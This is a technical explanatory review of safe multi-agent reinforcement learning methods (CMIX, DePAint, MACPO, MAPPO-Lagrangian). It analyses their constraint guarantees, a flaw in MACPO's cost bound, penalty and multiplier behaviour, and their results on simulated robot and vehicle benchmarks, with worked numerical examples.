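In the blocker game, agents cross a grid to the bottom row while blockers move left and right to stop them. The team loses 1 for each step before it arrives, and gets a small reward for moving closer. The peak constraint forbids entering a trap. Other cells have a cost of 0.1 or 1.0, and the average cost per agent and step must not exceed 0.3. An agent that arrives in five moves can enter one cell with a cost of 1.0, which gives an average of 0.28, but a second would raise it to 0.46. The best strategy wins in five steps and meets both constraints.

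Liu and colleagues compared CMIX with QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns its values separately. None of these three accounts for the constraints. A fourth method, C-IQL, adds the constraints to IQL in much the same way as CMIX does.

| Method | Steps to win | Trap violations | Average cost limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | fewest | many | not met |
| IQL | close to CMIX | many | not met |
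| VDN | worse than CMIX | many | not met |
| C-IQL | worse than CMIX | almost none | slightly exceeded |
| CMIX-S | second to QMIX | almost none | slightly exceeded |
| CMIX-M | second to QMIX | almost none | met |

"Worse" here means that the results varied more or learning took longer. Liu and colleagues published these results as training curves, without a table of final values. They attribute CMIX-S's excess cost to the limited range of functions that a single mixing network can represent.

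The second task was much larger, with between 30 and 60 simulated vehicles in three mobile-phone cells. Each vehicle had to choose whether to receive data directly from a base station or through a neighbouring vehicle. The aim was a high total transmission rate, shared fairly. Each vehicle's delay had to stay below a threshold (a peak constraint), and the average delay over all vehicles had to stay below 60. Liu and colleagues added three comparison methods without learning agents: always using the direct link, always taking the fastest path, and DCRA, an existing routing algorithm.

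QMIX and VDN got the highest rewards because they ignored the constraints. Both versions of CMIX got much higher rewards than the policy of always using the direct link, and CMIX-S also did better than always taking the fastest path. After training, CMIX-M, CMIX-S and C-IQL all met the peak constraint, which even the direct-link policy sometimes violated. Only the two versions of CMIX met the average constraint. CMIX-S got a higher reward than CMIX-M in this task, so neither version was better in both tasks.

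The comparison with C-IQL is the most useful, since QMIX, VDN and IQL were not trained to avoid violations. It suggests that the mixing network helps a constrained team to coordinate. However, neither experiment includes a method that penalises cost through a multiplier, so they provide no evidence that the max-min approach works better than such methods.

Liu and colleagues prove no bound on violations during or after training. During training, each agent sometimes explores by taking a random action without checking the constraints. If 40 vehicles each did this 5% of the time, at least one would act at random in 87% of steps. Gu and colleagues criticise CMIX for lacking a rigorous safety guarantee during training. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) point out that it has no convergence proof. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement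 Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues add that CMIX inherits the restrictions of value factorisation. They also write that all CMIX agents met the constraints in experiments, which overlooks CMIX-S's excess cost in the blocker game.

### How many violations a penalty allows

*DePAint* treats peak constraints in a similar way, but its agents train over a communication network, as in Safe Dec-PG. An average constraint requires an agent's expected accumulated utility, J_C, to be at least c, where higher utility means safer behaviour. Each time the agent breaks a peak constraint, the algorithm subtracts a large number M from its utility. M must exceed max J_C − c, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the average constraint, so that subtracting M once would put even the safest policy below c.

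This reasoning is correct if the violation is certain and happens at the first step. But J_C is an average over episodes, and a violation that happens only occasionally reduces it by only a fraction of M. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy's expected utility is 2 above the floor before any penalty, and that a share q of its episodes contain one violation at the first step. The penalty leaves a slack of 2 − qM, so the policy still passes if

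q ≤ 2/M

Up to a third of all episodes can contain a violation when M = 6, and up to 2% can when M = 100. Both values satisfy the condition on M if no policy can have a slack of more than 5. The condition guarantees only that q is below 1, so it rules out a policy that breaks the constraint at the first step of every episode, but not one that does so in most episodes.

Discounting weakens the penalty further. *DePAint* uses γ = 0.99, so a violation at step t reduces the discounted utility by only 0.99^t × M. The table shows the largest share of episodes that can contain a violation when the slack is 2.

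| Step of the violation | M = 6 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 91% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 300 | 100% | 41% | 4.1% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

With M = 100, a policy could break the peak constraint at step 500 of every episode and still pass. Limiting this to 2% of episodes would require an M of about 15,200. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) makes the general criticism that limits on discounted cumulative cost do not ensure safety at all times.

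CMIX has the same weakness, and its max-min rule may even favour the less safe policy. Suppose the best safe policy has a return of 10, while another has a return of 12 but breaks a peak constraint in 1% of episodes, again at the first step. With C = 100, the expected penalty is 1, which leaves a return of 11. If the return has the smallest margin for both policies, CMIX ranks the one with violations higher. Changing δ does not affect this comparison, because it shifts both return margins equally. Du and colleagues argue more generally that penalties conflict with other rewards, so even the optimal policy may break a safety constraint.

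A very large penalty would make the permitted share tiny, but it would also make learning harder. A penalty of 100 in 2% of episodes and a penalty of 10,000 in 0.02% both reduce expected utility by 2. The standard deviation of the penalty is about 14 in the first case and 141 in the second, so estimating the average penalty to the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many episodes in the second case. Until the agents have experienced enough violations, their estimates will usually be too optimistic.

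CMIX minimises squared error, so an error of 10,000 on one sample adds as much to the loss as an error of 1 on each of a hundred million samples. Correcting the large error can disturb the network's estimates for ordinary actions, whose values may differ by only a few units. *DePAint* uses policy gradients instead, but in its convergence analysis the bound on how quickly the gradient can change grows with M, and a larger bound generally requires smaller learning steps.

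*DePAint* doesn't report the value of M in its experiments or the number of peak violations, so readers can't tell how well the penalty worked. It reruns CMIX but compares only the return. A method can earn a higher return by taking more risks, so this comparison doesn't show which method is safer. Shmueli and Shperberg also cite CMIX, but they compare against MACPO on StarCraft.

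## MACPO: constrained policy updates made one agent at a time

CMIX and *DePAint* subtract a penalty after agents have broken a constraint. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) instead predicts how a policy change would affect cost and looks for the best change whose predicted cost stays within the limit. Gu and colleagues built it from constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which makes such predictions for a single agent, and HATRPO, which updates a team's agents one after another but has no cost limits. Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues (2023) published a journal version, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, in *Artificial Intelligence*.

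*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that CPO bounds the worst violation an update can cause. Gu and colleagues make a stronger claim for MACPO, that the team's reward never falls from one iteration to the next and that every agent's cost stays within its limit throughout training. However, their proof of the cost guarantee contains an error, and the algorithm they tested takes far larger steps than their theorem allows.

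### Taking turns

The two cars at the junction exceeded their limit because each calculated its update using the other's old policy. In MACPO, the agents update one at a time, and each calculates its update using the new policies of the agents that went before it.

The method relies on a way of splitting the team's advantage among the agents. Put the agents in any order. Agent h's term, A^h, is the change in the team's expected return when agent h's action becomes known, given the actions of the agents before it. The agents after it still act at random according to their old policies. The terms add up to the advantage of the joint action:

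A(s, a^1, …, a^n) = A^1(s, a^1) + A^2(s, a^1, a^2) + … + A^n(s, a^1, …, a^n)

Each term is a difference between two expected returns, and all the returns except the first and the last cancel in the sum. The identity therefore holds for any task, without QMIX's monotonicity condition.

In a one-step version of the junction, the team earns 1 if exactly one car enters, and each car enters with probability 0.2. The expected reward is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If car 1 enters, this rises to 0.8, so car 1's term is 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. If car 2 then waits, the team earns 1 and car 2's term is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The two terms add up to 0.68, which is the reward of 1 minus the original expected reward of 0.32. If car 2 also enters, the team earns 0 and car 2's term is −0.8.

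Under the old policies, entering has an advantage of 0.48 for either car. If both cars update at once, both become more likely to enter, and if both end up always entering, the team's reward is 0. If car 1 instead updates first and switches to always entering, car 2's advantage is 0.2 for waiting and −0.8 for entering, so it waits and the team's reward is 1.

This calculation has no later steps. In a longer task, a new policy also changes which states the agents reach, and the advantages describe only the old policies. So each agent has to stay close to its old policy. MACPO measures the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If a car's probability of entering changes from p to q, the divergence is

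p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between p and q is zero if p = q, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change. Let D_h be the largest KL divergence between agent h's old and new policies over all states.

In each iteration, the procedure in the theorem draws a random order of agents. Agent h then looks for the policy that maximises L_h − νD_h. Here L_h is the discounted sum of agent h's advantage terms over the states that the old joint policy visits, with earlier agents using their new policies. The constant ν is 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)². A bound from single-agent theory, applied to the joint policy, gives

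J_R(new) ≥ J_R(old) + Σ_h (L_h − νD_h)

If agent h's old policy is among the safe choices, the agent can keep it, and L_h and D_h are then both zero. Its best choice therefore contributes at least zero to the sum, so reward cannot fall.

### The reserve for other agents' changes

Gu and colleagues predict cost with a similar formula. Let A_C^i(s, a^i) be agent i's cost advantage for its own action, averaged over what the other agents would do under their old policies. Let L_C^i be the discounted sum of these advantages under agent i's new policy. Their Lemma 4.3 is

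J_C^i(new) ≤ J_C^i(old) + L_C^i + ν^i (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n)

with ν^i = 4γ max|A_C^i| / (1 − γ)². The term L_C^i is the predicted effect of agent i's own change. The last term works as a reserve for everything the prediction leaves out, including the changes of all the other agents. It is a sum over agents because the KL divergence of a product policy is the sum of the agents' divergences.

An agent's new policy must keep the bound on that agent's cost within its limit, counting the reserve that earlier agents have used. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one must also stay within a radius calculated from the room that every other agent has left under its own cost limit.

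Suppose agents 1 and 2 have costs of 9 and 9.5, and both have a limit of 10 and the same constant ν. Agent 1 updates first. Agent 2 is 0.5 below its limit, so agent 1 may choose a change with a reserve νD_1 of at most 0.5. It picks one with a reserve of 0.2 and a predicted cost increase of 0.3, which brings its own bound to 9.5. This change also raises agent 2's bound to 9.7 before agent 2 updates, so agent 2's own predicted increase and reserve can total at most 0.3. The agent that goes last has the least room, but the order is random, so it isn't always the same agent.

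Theorem 4.4 combines the two bounds. Reward never decreases from one joint policy in the sequence to the next, and each agent's cost stays within its limit under every joint policy, including the initial one.

### An error in the cost bound

In this game, an agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. If two warehouse robots in neighbouring cells try to swap places and crash, the crash depends on both actions, so neither robot's cost can reflect it at that step. The cost can reflect it one step later if the next state records the crash. But if the state lists only positions, it will look the same as if two robots had moved normally, and if the crash ends the episode, there is no next step. To limit such collisions, a designer has to add a collision record to the state or let the cost depend on the joint action.

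The robot tasks that Gu and colleagues built do not fit the formulation either. In two of them, the cost at step t is 1 if the robot's torso is too close to a wall at step t + 1. The torso's position at step t + 1 depends on the actions of all the agents that move the robot's joints.

Even when immediate costs do fit, an agent's later costs depend on what others do, and this makes Lemma 4.3 false as stated. Suppose a van decides at each step whether to block a car's lane for the next step. The car pays 1 for every step in which its lane is blocked, and nothing it does makes any difference. The lane is clear at first, the van blocks it with probability 0.05, and γ = 0.99. The car's expected cost is

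0.05 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.05 × 99 = 4.95

Suppose the car's limit is 10. Its own actions have no effect, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so are its L_C and ν. According to the lemma, the car's cost can't rise above 4.95 whatever the van does, but it rises to 49.5 if the van begins to block the lane half of the time. The radius formula doesn't prevent this because it divides the car's remaining room, 5.05, by a constant that is zero, so the car's limit places no restriction on the van.

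The mistake is that the proof uses the wrong cost advantage. It applies a single-agent result to the joint policy, which requires the cost advantage of the joint action, but it substitutes the advantage of agent i's own action, which is averaged over the other agents' old behaviour. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) restates the lemma and the safety guarantee without correcting this.

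*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) adapts the lemma to team costs and takes the maximum in ν over joint actions, so the constant is no longer zero in the van example. However, the predicted change is still computed with every agent but one at its old policy. Suppose the van blocks the lane with probability 0.5 and raises this to 0.501. The car's cost rises by 99 × 0.001 = 0.099. ν is now 19,602 and the KL divergence is 0.000002, so the reserve is about 0.039. If agent i in the lemma is the car, the predicted change is zero, and the bound fails because the reserve is smaller than the true increase. With smaller steps, the reserve covers an even smaller share of the increase, because the increase shrinks in proportion to the step and the reserve shrinks with its square.

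A correct version uses the same decomposition that works for reward, splitting the joint cost advantage into one term per agent, calculated in the order of the updates. Each agent then checks how its change would affect every agent's cost, so in a team of n agents with one cost each, it faces n cost constraints. If the starting policy is safe, keeping the old policy still satisfies them all, so both halves of the theorem hold again. The van would now need to know how its behaviour affects the car's cost. In the joint-action form of Safe Dec-PG, it gets that information through the trackers.

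### How small a guaranteed step is

Correcting the lemma does not make the permitted steps any larger. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1,

ν = 4 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01² = 39,600

Suppose four agents are each 1 below their cost limits and make policy changes with no predicted effect on cost. If they share this margin equally, each may change its policy by a KL divergence of up to 1 / (4 × 39,600), or about 0.0000063. Gu and colleagues used a KL radius of 0.0065 for tasks with walking and running robots, and 0.001 for those with robot arms. The table converts these numbers into changes in the probability of an action that an agent initially takes with probability 0.5.

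| Source of the radius | KL divergence | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, room of 0.2 | 0.0000013 | 0.0008 |
| Bound, room of 1 | 0.0000063 | 0.0018 |
| Setting for robot arms | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Setting for walking and running robots | 0.0065 | 0.057 |

The radius of 0.0065 is about 1,030 times what the bound allows when the room below the cost limit is 1. On the four-legged Ant robot, the limit was 0.2, so the room was at most 0.2 and the radius was over 5,000 times what the bound allows.

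The KL divergence grows with the square of the policy change, so the policy changes differ less than the radii do. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 260 updates at the bound's radius and about eight at a radius of 0.0065. Gu and colleagues used 16,000 simulated steps per update, so 260 updates would take about 4.2 million steps.

At the radius used, the bound no longer restricts anything. Four agents that each move by a KL divergence of 0.0065 need a reserve of 4 × 0.0065 × 39,600, or about 1,030, but the discounted total cost cannot exceed 100 if cost is at most 1 per step. The assumed advantage of 1 is also favourable. An action that leaves a robot stuck beside a wall, incurring a cost of 1 at every later step, could have a cost advantage close to 100, which would shrink the permitted KL divergence another hundredfold.

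MACPO's larger steps may still usually be safe, because the bound covers the worst case and real changes in cost may be far smaller. But the theorem does not apply to steps of that size, so if the tested algorithm stays within its cost limits, it must be because its predictions are good enough.

### How the implemented algorithm chooses a step

The theorem's procedure needs the largest KL divergence over all states, which a program cannot compute for a neural network with a large state space. MACPO solves a simpler problem at each agent's turn. Let x be the change in the agent's parameters, g the gradient of its reward objective and b the gradient of its own predicted cost. Let e be its current cost minus its limit, and let the matrix H describe how quickly the KL divergence grows around the current policy. The agent solves

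maximise g·x subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The condition with H keeps x inside an ellipse around the current parameters, and the cost condition removes the part of the ellipse where predicted cost is over the limit. If the remaining part has an interior, the solution has the form

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹ (g − v b)

where λ is the multiplier for the trust region and v the multiplier for cost. MACPO solves for both afresh at each update. *SafeDiSTL* draws the same distinction between CPO's multipliers and those that accumulate over training. Without a running total, v avoids the usual lag.

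For an example with two parameters, let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, so the ellipse is a circle of radius 0.2. Let g = (1, 1) and b = (5, 0).

| Cost minus limit | Step x | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost | Predicted cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0.14, 0.14) | +0.28 | +0.71 | −1.29 |
| −0.6 | (0.12, 0.16) | +0.28 | +0.60 | 0 |
| +0.6 | (−0.12, 0.16) | +0.04 | −0.60 | 0 |
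| +1.5 | (−0.20, 0) | −0.20 | −1.00 | +0.5 |

With 2 units of room, the limit has no effect and the agent takes the best step for reward. With 0.6 units it turns slightly to stay within the limit. When cost is 0.6 too high, the agent can still return to the limit in one step and gain a little reward. But no step inside the circle can reduce predicted cost by more than 1, so an excess of 1.5 leaves no feasible update. MACPO then takes a recovery step,

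x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

which reduces predicted cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores reward. Gu and colleagues give this formula for agents with one cost each.

After calculating a direction, MACPO runs a backtracking line search. It tries the full step and then shrinks it until the sampled reward objective improves and the sampled cost constraints hold, or until it runs out of attempts. The main differences from the theorem are these:

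| Theorem | Implemented algorithm |
|---|---|
| Largest KL divergence in any state | Average KL divergence over visited states, with a quadratic approximation |
| Radius calculated from the other agents' remaining room | One fixed radius for every agent |
| Cost bound with a reserve for all agents' changes | Linear prediction of the agent's own cost, with no reserve |
| Exact costs and advantages | Estimates from sampled episodes and learned critics |
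| Exact best policy in the safe set | Approximate direction and a line search of limited length |
| Old policy always available as a safe choice | Recovery step if there is no feasible update |

Because the KL divergence is averaged over states, an update can change the policy most in rare states, which are often the dangerous ones. Suppose a car enters with probability 0.01 when another car is close, and an update raises this to 0.9. The KL divergence in those states is about 2.2. If they make up 0.2% of visited states and nothing else changes, the average is about 0.0044, within the radius of 0.0065. The predicted cost may still show that the update is dangerous, but only if the sample contains enough of these states.

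The samples can be too small to estimate expected cost reliably. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a batch of 16,000 steps contains only 16 episodes. If 10% of episodes cost 4 and the rest cost nothing, the expected cost is 0.4, twice the Ant robot's limit. But the probability that all 16 episodes cost nothing is 0.9^16, or about 19%, and an estimate based on that batch alone would be zero. *SafeDiSTL* lists sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches as reasons why MACPO's practical updates do not guarantee that constraints hold on every trajectory.

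Using a fixed radius removes the only part of the original procedure meant to protect other agents. In the van example, the implemented algorithm would constrain the van's own cost but not the car's. The car would then be over its limit at its next turn and have no action that could help.

### Starting outside the limits

Theorem 4.4 covers every policy in the sequence, including the initial one, so it can hold only if the initial policy meets the cost limits. Gu and colleagues write in a comment in their pseudocode for the same procedure that unsafe initial policies are allowed, and cite the experiments as support.

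The procedure fails in that case. If any agent other than the first in line is over its limit, the formula gives the first agent a negative radius. KL divergence is never negative, so no policy falls within that radius, not even the unchanged one. Gu and colleagues note in an appendix that the first radius is guaranteed to be non-negative only if the current policy is safe.

An untrained robot will often start outside its limits, and the implemented algorithm then depends on the recovery step. Gu and colleagues argue that recovery is easy because each update is small. That is reasonable when a safe policy has slightly overshot its limit, but small updates make recovery slower when the policy starts far over it. In the two-parameter example, a policy that starts 50 over its limit would need about 50 recovery steps if the gradient stayed the same, and reward could fall at each one. Each agent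 also reduces only its own cost, so one agent's recovery can raise another's cost.

In the first experiments, MACPO brought unsafe starting policies within their limits. This is evidence only about those tasks, and the theorem still doesn't cover unsafe starting policies. Applications where violations during training do real harm would need a safe starting policy.

*TRIDENT* (2026) also updates agents in sequence inside a trust region, but uses a Lyapunov constraint, which requires each update to bring the policy closer to the safe set. This suits an unsafe initial policy better than a guarantee that assumes the initial policy is safe. The paper treats an empty set of feasible updates as a separate failure mode and includes a recovery step for it. Sequential updates alone would not repair Lemma 4.3, because each agent's constraints would also have to include its effect on the other agents'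 costs.

### Larger teams

Adding agents makes the guarantee more demanding. The reserve is a sum over the team, so with the same room, the bound allows each of 40 agents only a tenth of the KL divergence it allows each of four. The agents also have to wait for one another, and the noise in their estimates grows from one agent to the next. To calculate agent h's objective, MACPO multiplies the sampled advantages by the ratio of new to old action probabilities for every earlier agent. At a KL divergence of 0.0065, each ratio raises the mean square of the product by about 1.3%, which compounds to 68% after 40 agents and a factor of 13 after 200.

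*Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the dependence on a global state. Each agent uses only information from neighbours at most κ links away in a network, and a truncated advantage function leaves out the rest of the team. The paper proves that updating these policies sequentially can improve joint reward and meet the safety constraints. Its practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, builds on MAPPO-Lagrangian, the simpler of Gu and colleagues' two methods.

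The proof relies on two assumptions that correlations between agents decay with distance. If influence halves with every link, for example, an agent four links away has a sixteenth of the influence it would have at no distance, so leaving it out causes a small error. These assumptions suit a long road where cars mainly affect those nearby. They would fail for ten robots carrying a payload together, where a slip by any one affects all the others at once. Locality also doesn't simplify the interaction between close neighbours, so a proof of safety still needs a correct account of how they change one another's costs.

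In tests on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found that Scal-MAPPO-L came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian or beat it on some tasks once κ was at least 3. One of those tasks was the Ant robot with four agents. In any connected network of four agents, each agent is within three links of all the others, so the algorithm excludes none of them at κ = 3. The result is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm works for large teams, which are the reason for truncating.

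*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, 2026) weakens the kind of assumption that such methods need. It represents the influences between agents as a matrix H^π (unrelated to MACPO's H), which depends on their policies. A stricter condition limits the total influence on each agent by requiring every row to add up to less than 1. The paper requires only that the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, be below 1. Suppose agent 2 influences agent 1 with strength 2, while agent 1 influences agent 2 with strength 0.1. The first row adds up to 2, which fails the stricter condition. But a disturbance that passes from one agent to the other and back shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the spectral radius is √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45, which meets the weaker condition.

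Under this condition, the truncation error shrinks exponentially as κ grows. The policies affect whether the condition holds. For softmax policies, a higher temperature makes actions more random and gives a tighter bound on how strongly agents influence one another through their actions. Chakraborty's guarantee for policy improvement is deterministic and assumes an oracle, so it does not cover the sampling errors that a trained team would face.

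## MAPPO-Lagrangian and the first experiments on simulated robots

To update each agent's policy, MACPO has to solve a system of equations involving the matrix H, which has a row and a column for each policy parameter. For a network with 5,000 parameters, H has 25 million entries, though MACPO avoids storing them all. In the same paper, Gu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which needs only gradients. It penalizes each agent's costs through a multiplier instead of searching for the best update within a predicted limit.

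MAPPO-Lagrangian is named after MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method for teams without cost limits. Both methods train agents with the help of a central critic, but MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents one after another in random order, as MACPO does. That makes it closer to HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents sequentially.

### One clipped update

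At its turn, an agent combines reward and cost into a single advantage:

A^λ = M − λ A_C

M is the team's reward advantage multiplied by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated, as in MACPO. A_C is the agent's own cost advantage, and λ is its multiplier. An agent with several costs subtracts one λA_C term for each. Unlike M, A_C isn't corrected for the earlier agents' updates, so it is calculated as if all other agents still behaved as before. MACPO's cost bound rests on the same mistake.

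The agent then changes its policy to increase the average, over the sampled steps, of

min( ρ A^λ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A^λ )

Here ρ is the new probability of the sampled action divided by its old probability, and clip moves ρ to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Gu and colleagues used ε = 0.2. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective, with one multiplier for each agent.

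Suppose that in one of the samples car 2 entered the junction, which its old policy did with probability 0.5. The joint action had a reward advantage of 2. Car 1 has already updated its policy and is now 1.1 times as likely to take its sampled action, so M = 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. Entering has a cost advantage of 3 for car 2. If λ = 0.9, then A^λ = 2.2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.5.

| New probability of entering | ρ | ρ A^λ | Clipped ρ times A^λ | Objective |
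|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

For this sample, the objective improves as the probability that car 2 enters falls to 0.40, but lowering it further brings no more improvement. If an earlier step had raised the probability to 0.65, the objective would still favor lowering it, because taking the minimum leaves changes in the wrong direction unclipped. If λ were zero, A^λ would be 2.2, and the objective for the same sample would instead improve as the probability rose, until it reached 0.60.

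Clipping restricts policy changes less tightly than MACPO's trust region does. It removes the incentive to move one action's probability too far, but other samples can still push that probability further because all states share the same network parameters. *SafeDiSTL* points out that clipping and a limited number of updates don't keep every iteration within the limits, and that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not inherit the guarantees of the theoretical procedure. Gu and colleagues claimed these guarantees for both of their methods in their 2021 abstract, but the abstract of the 2023 journal version more accurately calls the methods approximations to the theoretical solution.

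### The multiplier step

After each policy step, the agent adjusts its multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α [ (1 − γ) e + mean(ρ A_C) ])

Here e is the estimated cost minus the limit, and α is a step size, which Gu and colleagues set to 0.001. The factor 1 − γ converts a discounted total into an amount per step. The second term estimates how much the agent's latest change has raised or lowered its cost. Gu and colleagues report that each agent makes five of these updates at its turn.

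The published pseudocode needs some interpretation. It sums ρ A_C over the episode, although only an average would match the scale of the first term. It also computes A^λ before the five steps begin, while λ is still zero. If a program followed this order, cost would never affect the policy, so a working program has to recompute A^λ each time λ changes.

The estimate of e also differs from the constraint in the paper's mathematics. The constraint limits the discounted cost from the start of an episode, whereas the pseudocode averages the cost critic's estimates over all the states the agents visit. Suppose a robot walks safely for 500 steps and then spends the last 500 steps of the episode too close to a wall, at a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted cost from the start is about 0.65, which would meet a limit of 1, but an accurate critic's estimates would average about 50 over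 the visited states.

The average therefore protects better against late violations. It is roughly 100 times the cost per step, so a limit of 1 allows about ten unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

### What a reset erases

The pseudocode resets each agent's multiplier to zero at the start of that agent's turn. *SafeDiSTL*'s appendix describes a MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline that also resets the multipliers at each actor's optimisation phase. Other implementations don't reset the multiplier during training. OmniSafe, a software library whose version of this method trains a single agent, creates the multiplier once and updates it from the average episode cost before each policy update. Shmueli and Shperberg use one multiplier for the whole team and keep its value from one iteration to the next.

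Resetting the multiplier discards the effect of violations in earlier iterations. Suppose the cost stays 4 above the limit and each multiplier step raises λ by 0.02 times this excess, or 0.08. If an unsafe action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, the agent starts to avoid it only when λ is above 0.5.

| Iteration | λ at the five policy steps, carried over | λ at the five policy steps, reset |
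|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.72 | 0 to 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.80 to 1.12 | 0 to 0.32 |

If the agent carries the multiplier over, the unsafe action becomes unattractive halfway through the second iteration. If it resets the multiplier, λ never exceeds 0.32 at a policy step, and the agent may keep favouring the unsafe action throughout training. Resetting also makes the first policy step of every turn ignore cost, even if the agent has been over its limit for the last hundred iterations.

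Resetting the multiplier also causes a more fundamental problem, because the multiplier then has to build up again from a new excess at every turn. In the example, an average λ of 0.5 over the five policy steps would require the cost to stay about 12.5 above the limit. Proportional control behaves the same way, since its correction depends on the present error and disappears with it. A carried-over multiplier can stay at 0.5 after cost has fallen to the limit, so it can keep applying the penalty that the task requires.

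Resetting the multiplier has some advantages. A reset multiplier can't stay high for long after the agents have become safe, so it avoids most of the lag that makes cost and reward oscillate. It also can't grow indefinitely when the cost limit is zero. A larger step size would make it stronger, at the risk of abrupt changes within a turn. Carrying the multiplier over also requires a compromise. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a high starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, while low ones can lead to constraint violations.

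With the published settings, resetting λ would leave almost no penalty. If cost is at most 1 per step, (1 − γ)e can't exceed 1. Leaving aside the smaller correction for the latest policy change, five steps of size 0.001 would therefore raise λ to at most 0.005, and the last policy step would use λ = 0.004. Even if the program adjusted λ after each of the 40 mini-batches listed in the settings, in all five passes, λ could reach at most 0.2, and only if the robot was unsafe at every step.

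Yet Gu and colleagues reported costs close to zero, which would be hard to achieve with a multiplier of 0.004 unless cost advantages were hundreds of times larger than reward advantages. Their program probably did something different from the pseudocode. The settings include a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which the paper doesn't explain. If this was the multiplier's starting value, cost mattered from the first policy step.

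It may also have mattered almost equally throughout training. Under a limit of 0.2, a robot with no cost has e = −0.2, which lowers λ by 0.000002 per step. At that rate, λ would take 390,000 steps to fall from 0.78 to zero. If λ barely changed, the method would have behaved much like one with a fixed penalty, and the limit would have made little difference.

### Robots split into agents

Gu and colleagues had no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning, so they built two. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo extends an existing set of tasks in which several agents control parts of a robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, keeping the original rewards and adding obstacles and costs. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite does the same for simulated Franka robot arms.

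The name of a task shows how it divides the robot. The four-legged Ant has eight joints. In the 2x4 version, two agents control four joints each, and in the 4x2 version, four agents control two each. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with six joints, and ManyAgent Ant is a longer robot made of linked ant-like segments. The table lists the tasks for which Gu and colleagues published results.

| Task | Divisions | Cost of 1 per step when | Limit |
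|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2x4, 2x4d, 4x2 | the torso is within 1.8 m of a wall, or the robot topples over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | 2x3, 3x2, 6x1 | the torso is within 1.8 m of a wall, or the robot topples over | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2x3, 3x2, 6x1 | the torso is within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
| TwoArmPegInHole | versions include 2x7 and 14x1 | the peg touches or comes too close to a forbidden area | 30 |

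Robosuite also has tasks where an arm lifts or stacks a block while keeping its gripper at least 2 cm from the table, but the paper has no training curves for them. Another test used ManyAgent Ant in a wider corridor with 30-degree bends and a cost limit of 10. The paper's table of cost limits refers only to MACPO, so it's unclear whether MAPPO-Lagrangian always had the same limits.

Each method had five training runs, each with a different random seed. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps for the walking and running robots and 2,000 for the arms.

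Gu and colleagues compared their two methods with IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, none of which has a cost limit. In IPPO, every agent learns independently.

### Low costs and some lost reward

Both constrained methods started with unsafe policies and brought their costs down to zero or almost zero. The three unconstrained methods exceeded the limits by a wide margin. MACPO's cost fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limits early in training before it settled. Gu and colleagues explain that five gradient steps may not be enough to solve an agent's constrained problem accurately that early, and suggest taking more.

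MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. Both often outperformed IPPO, and on the Ant MAPPO-Lagrangian also beat MAPPO, which has no constraint. MAPPO-Lagrangian used sequential updates and MAPPO did not, so this result doesn't show that the constraint improved learning. The penalty for toppling over may have helped too, since a fallen robot can't walk. HAPPO is a fairer comparison, and neither constrained method exceeded its reward on any task. The constraints therefore seem to have reduced reward somewhat, but Gu and colleagues published only curves, so the exact amount is hard to determine.

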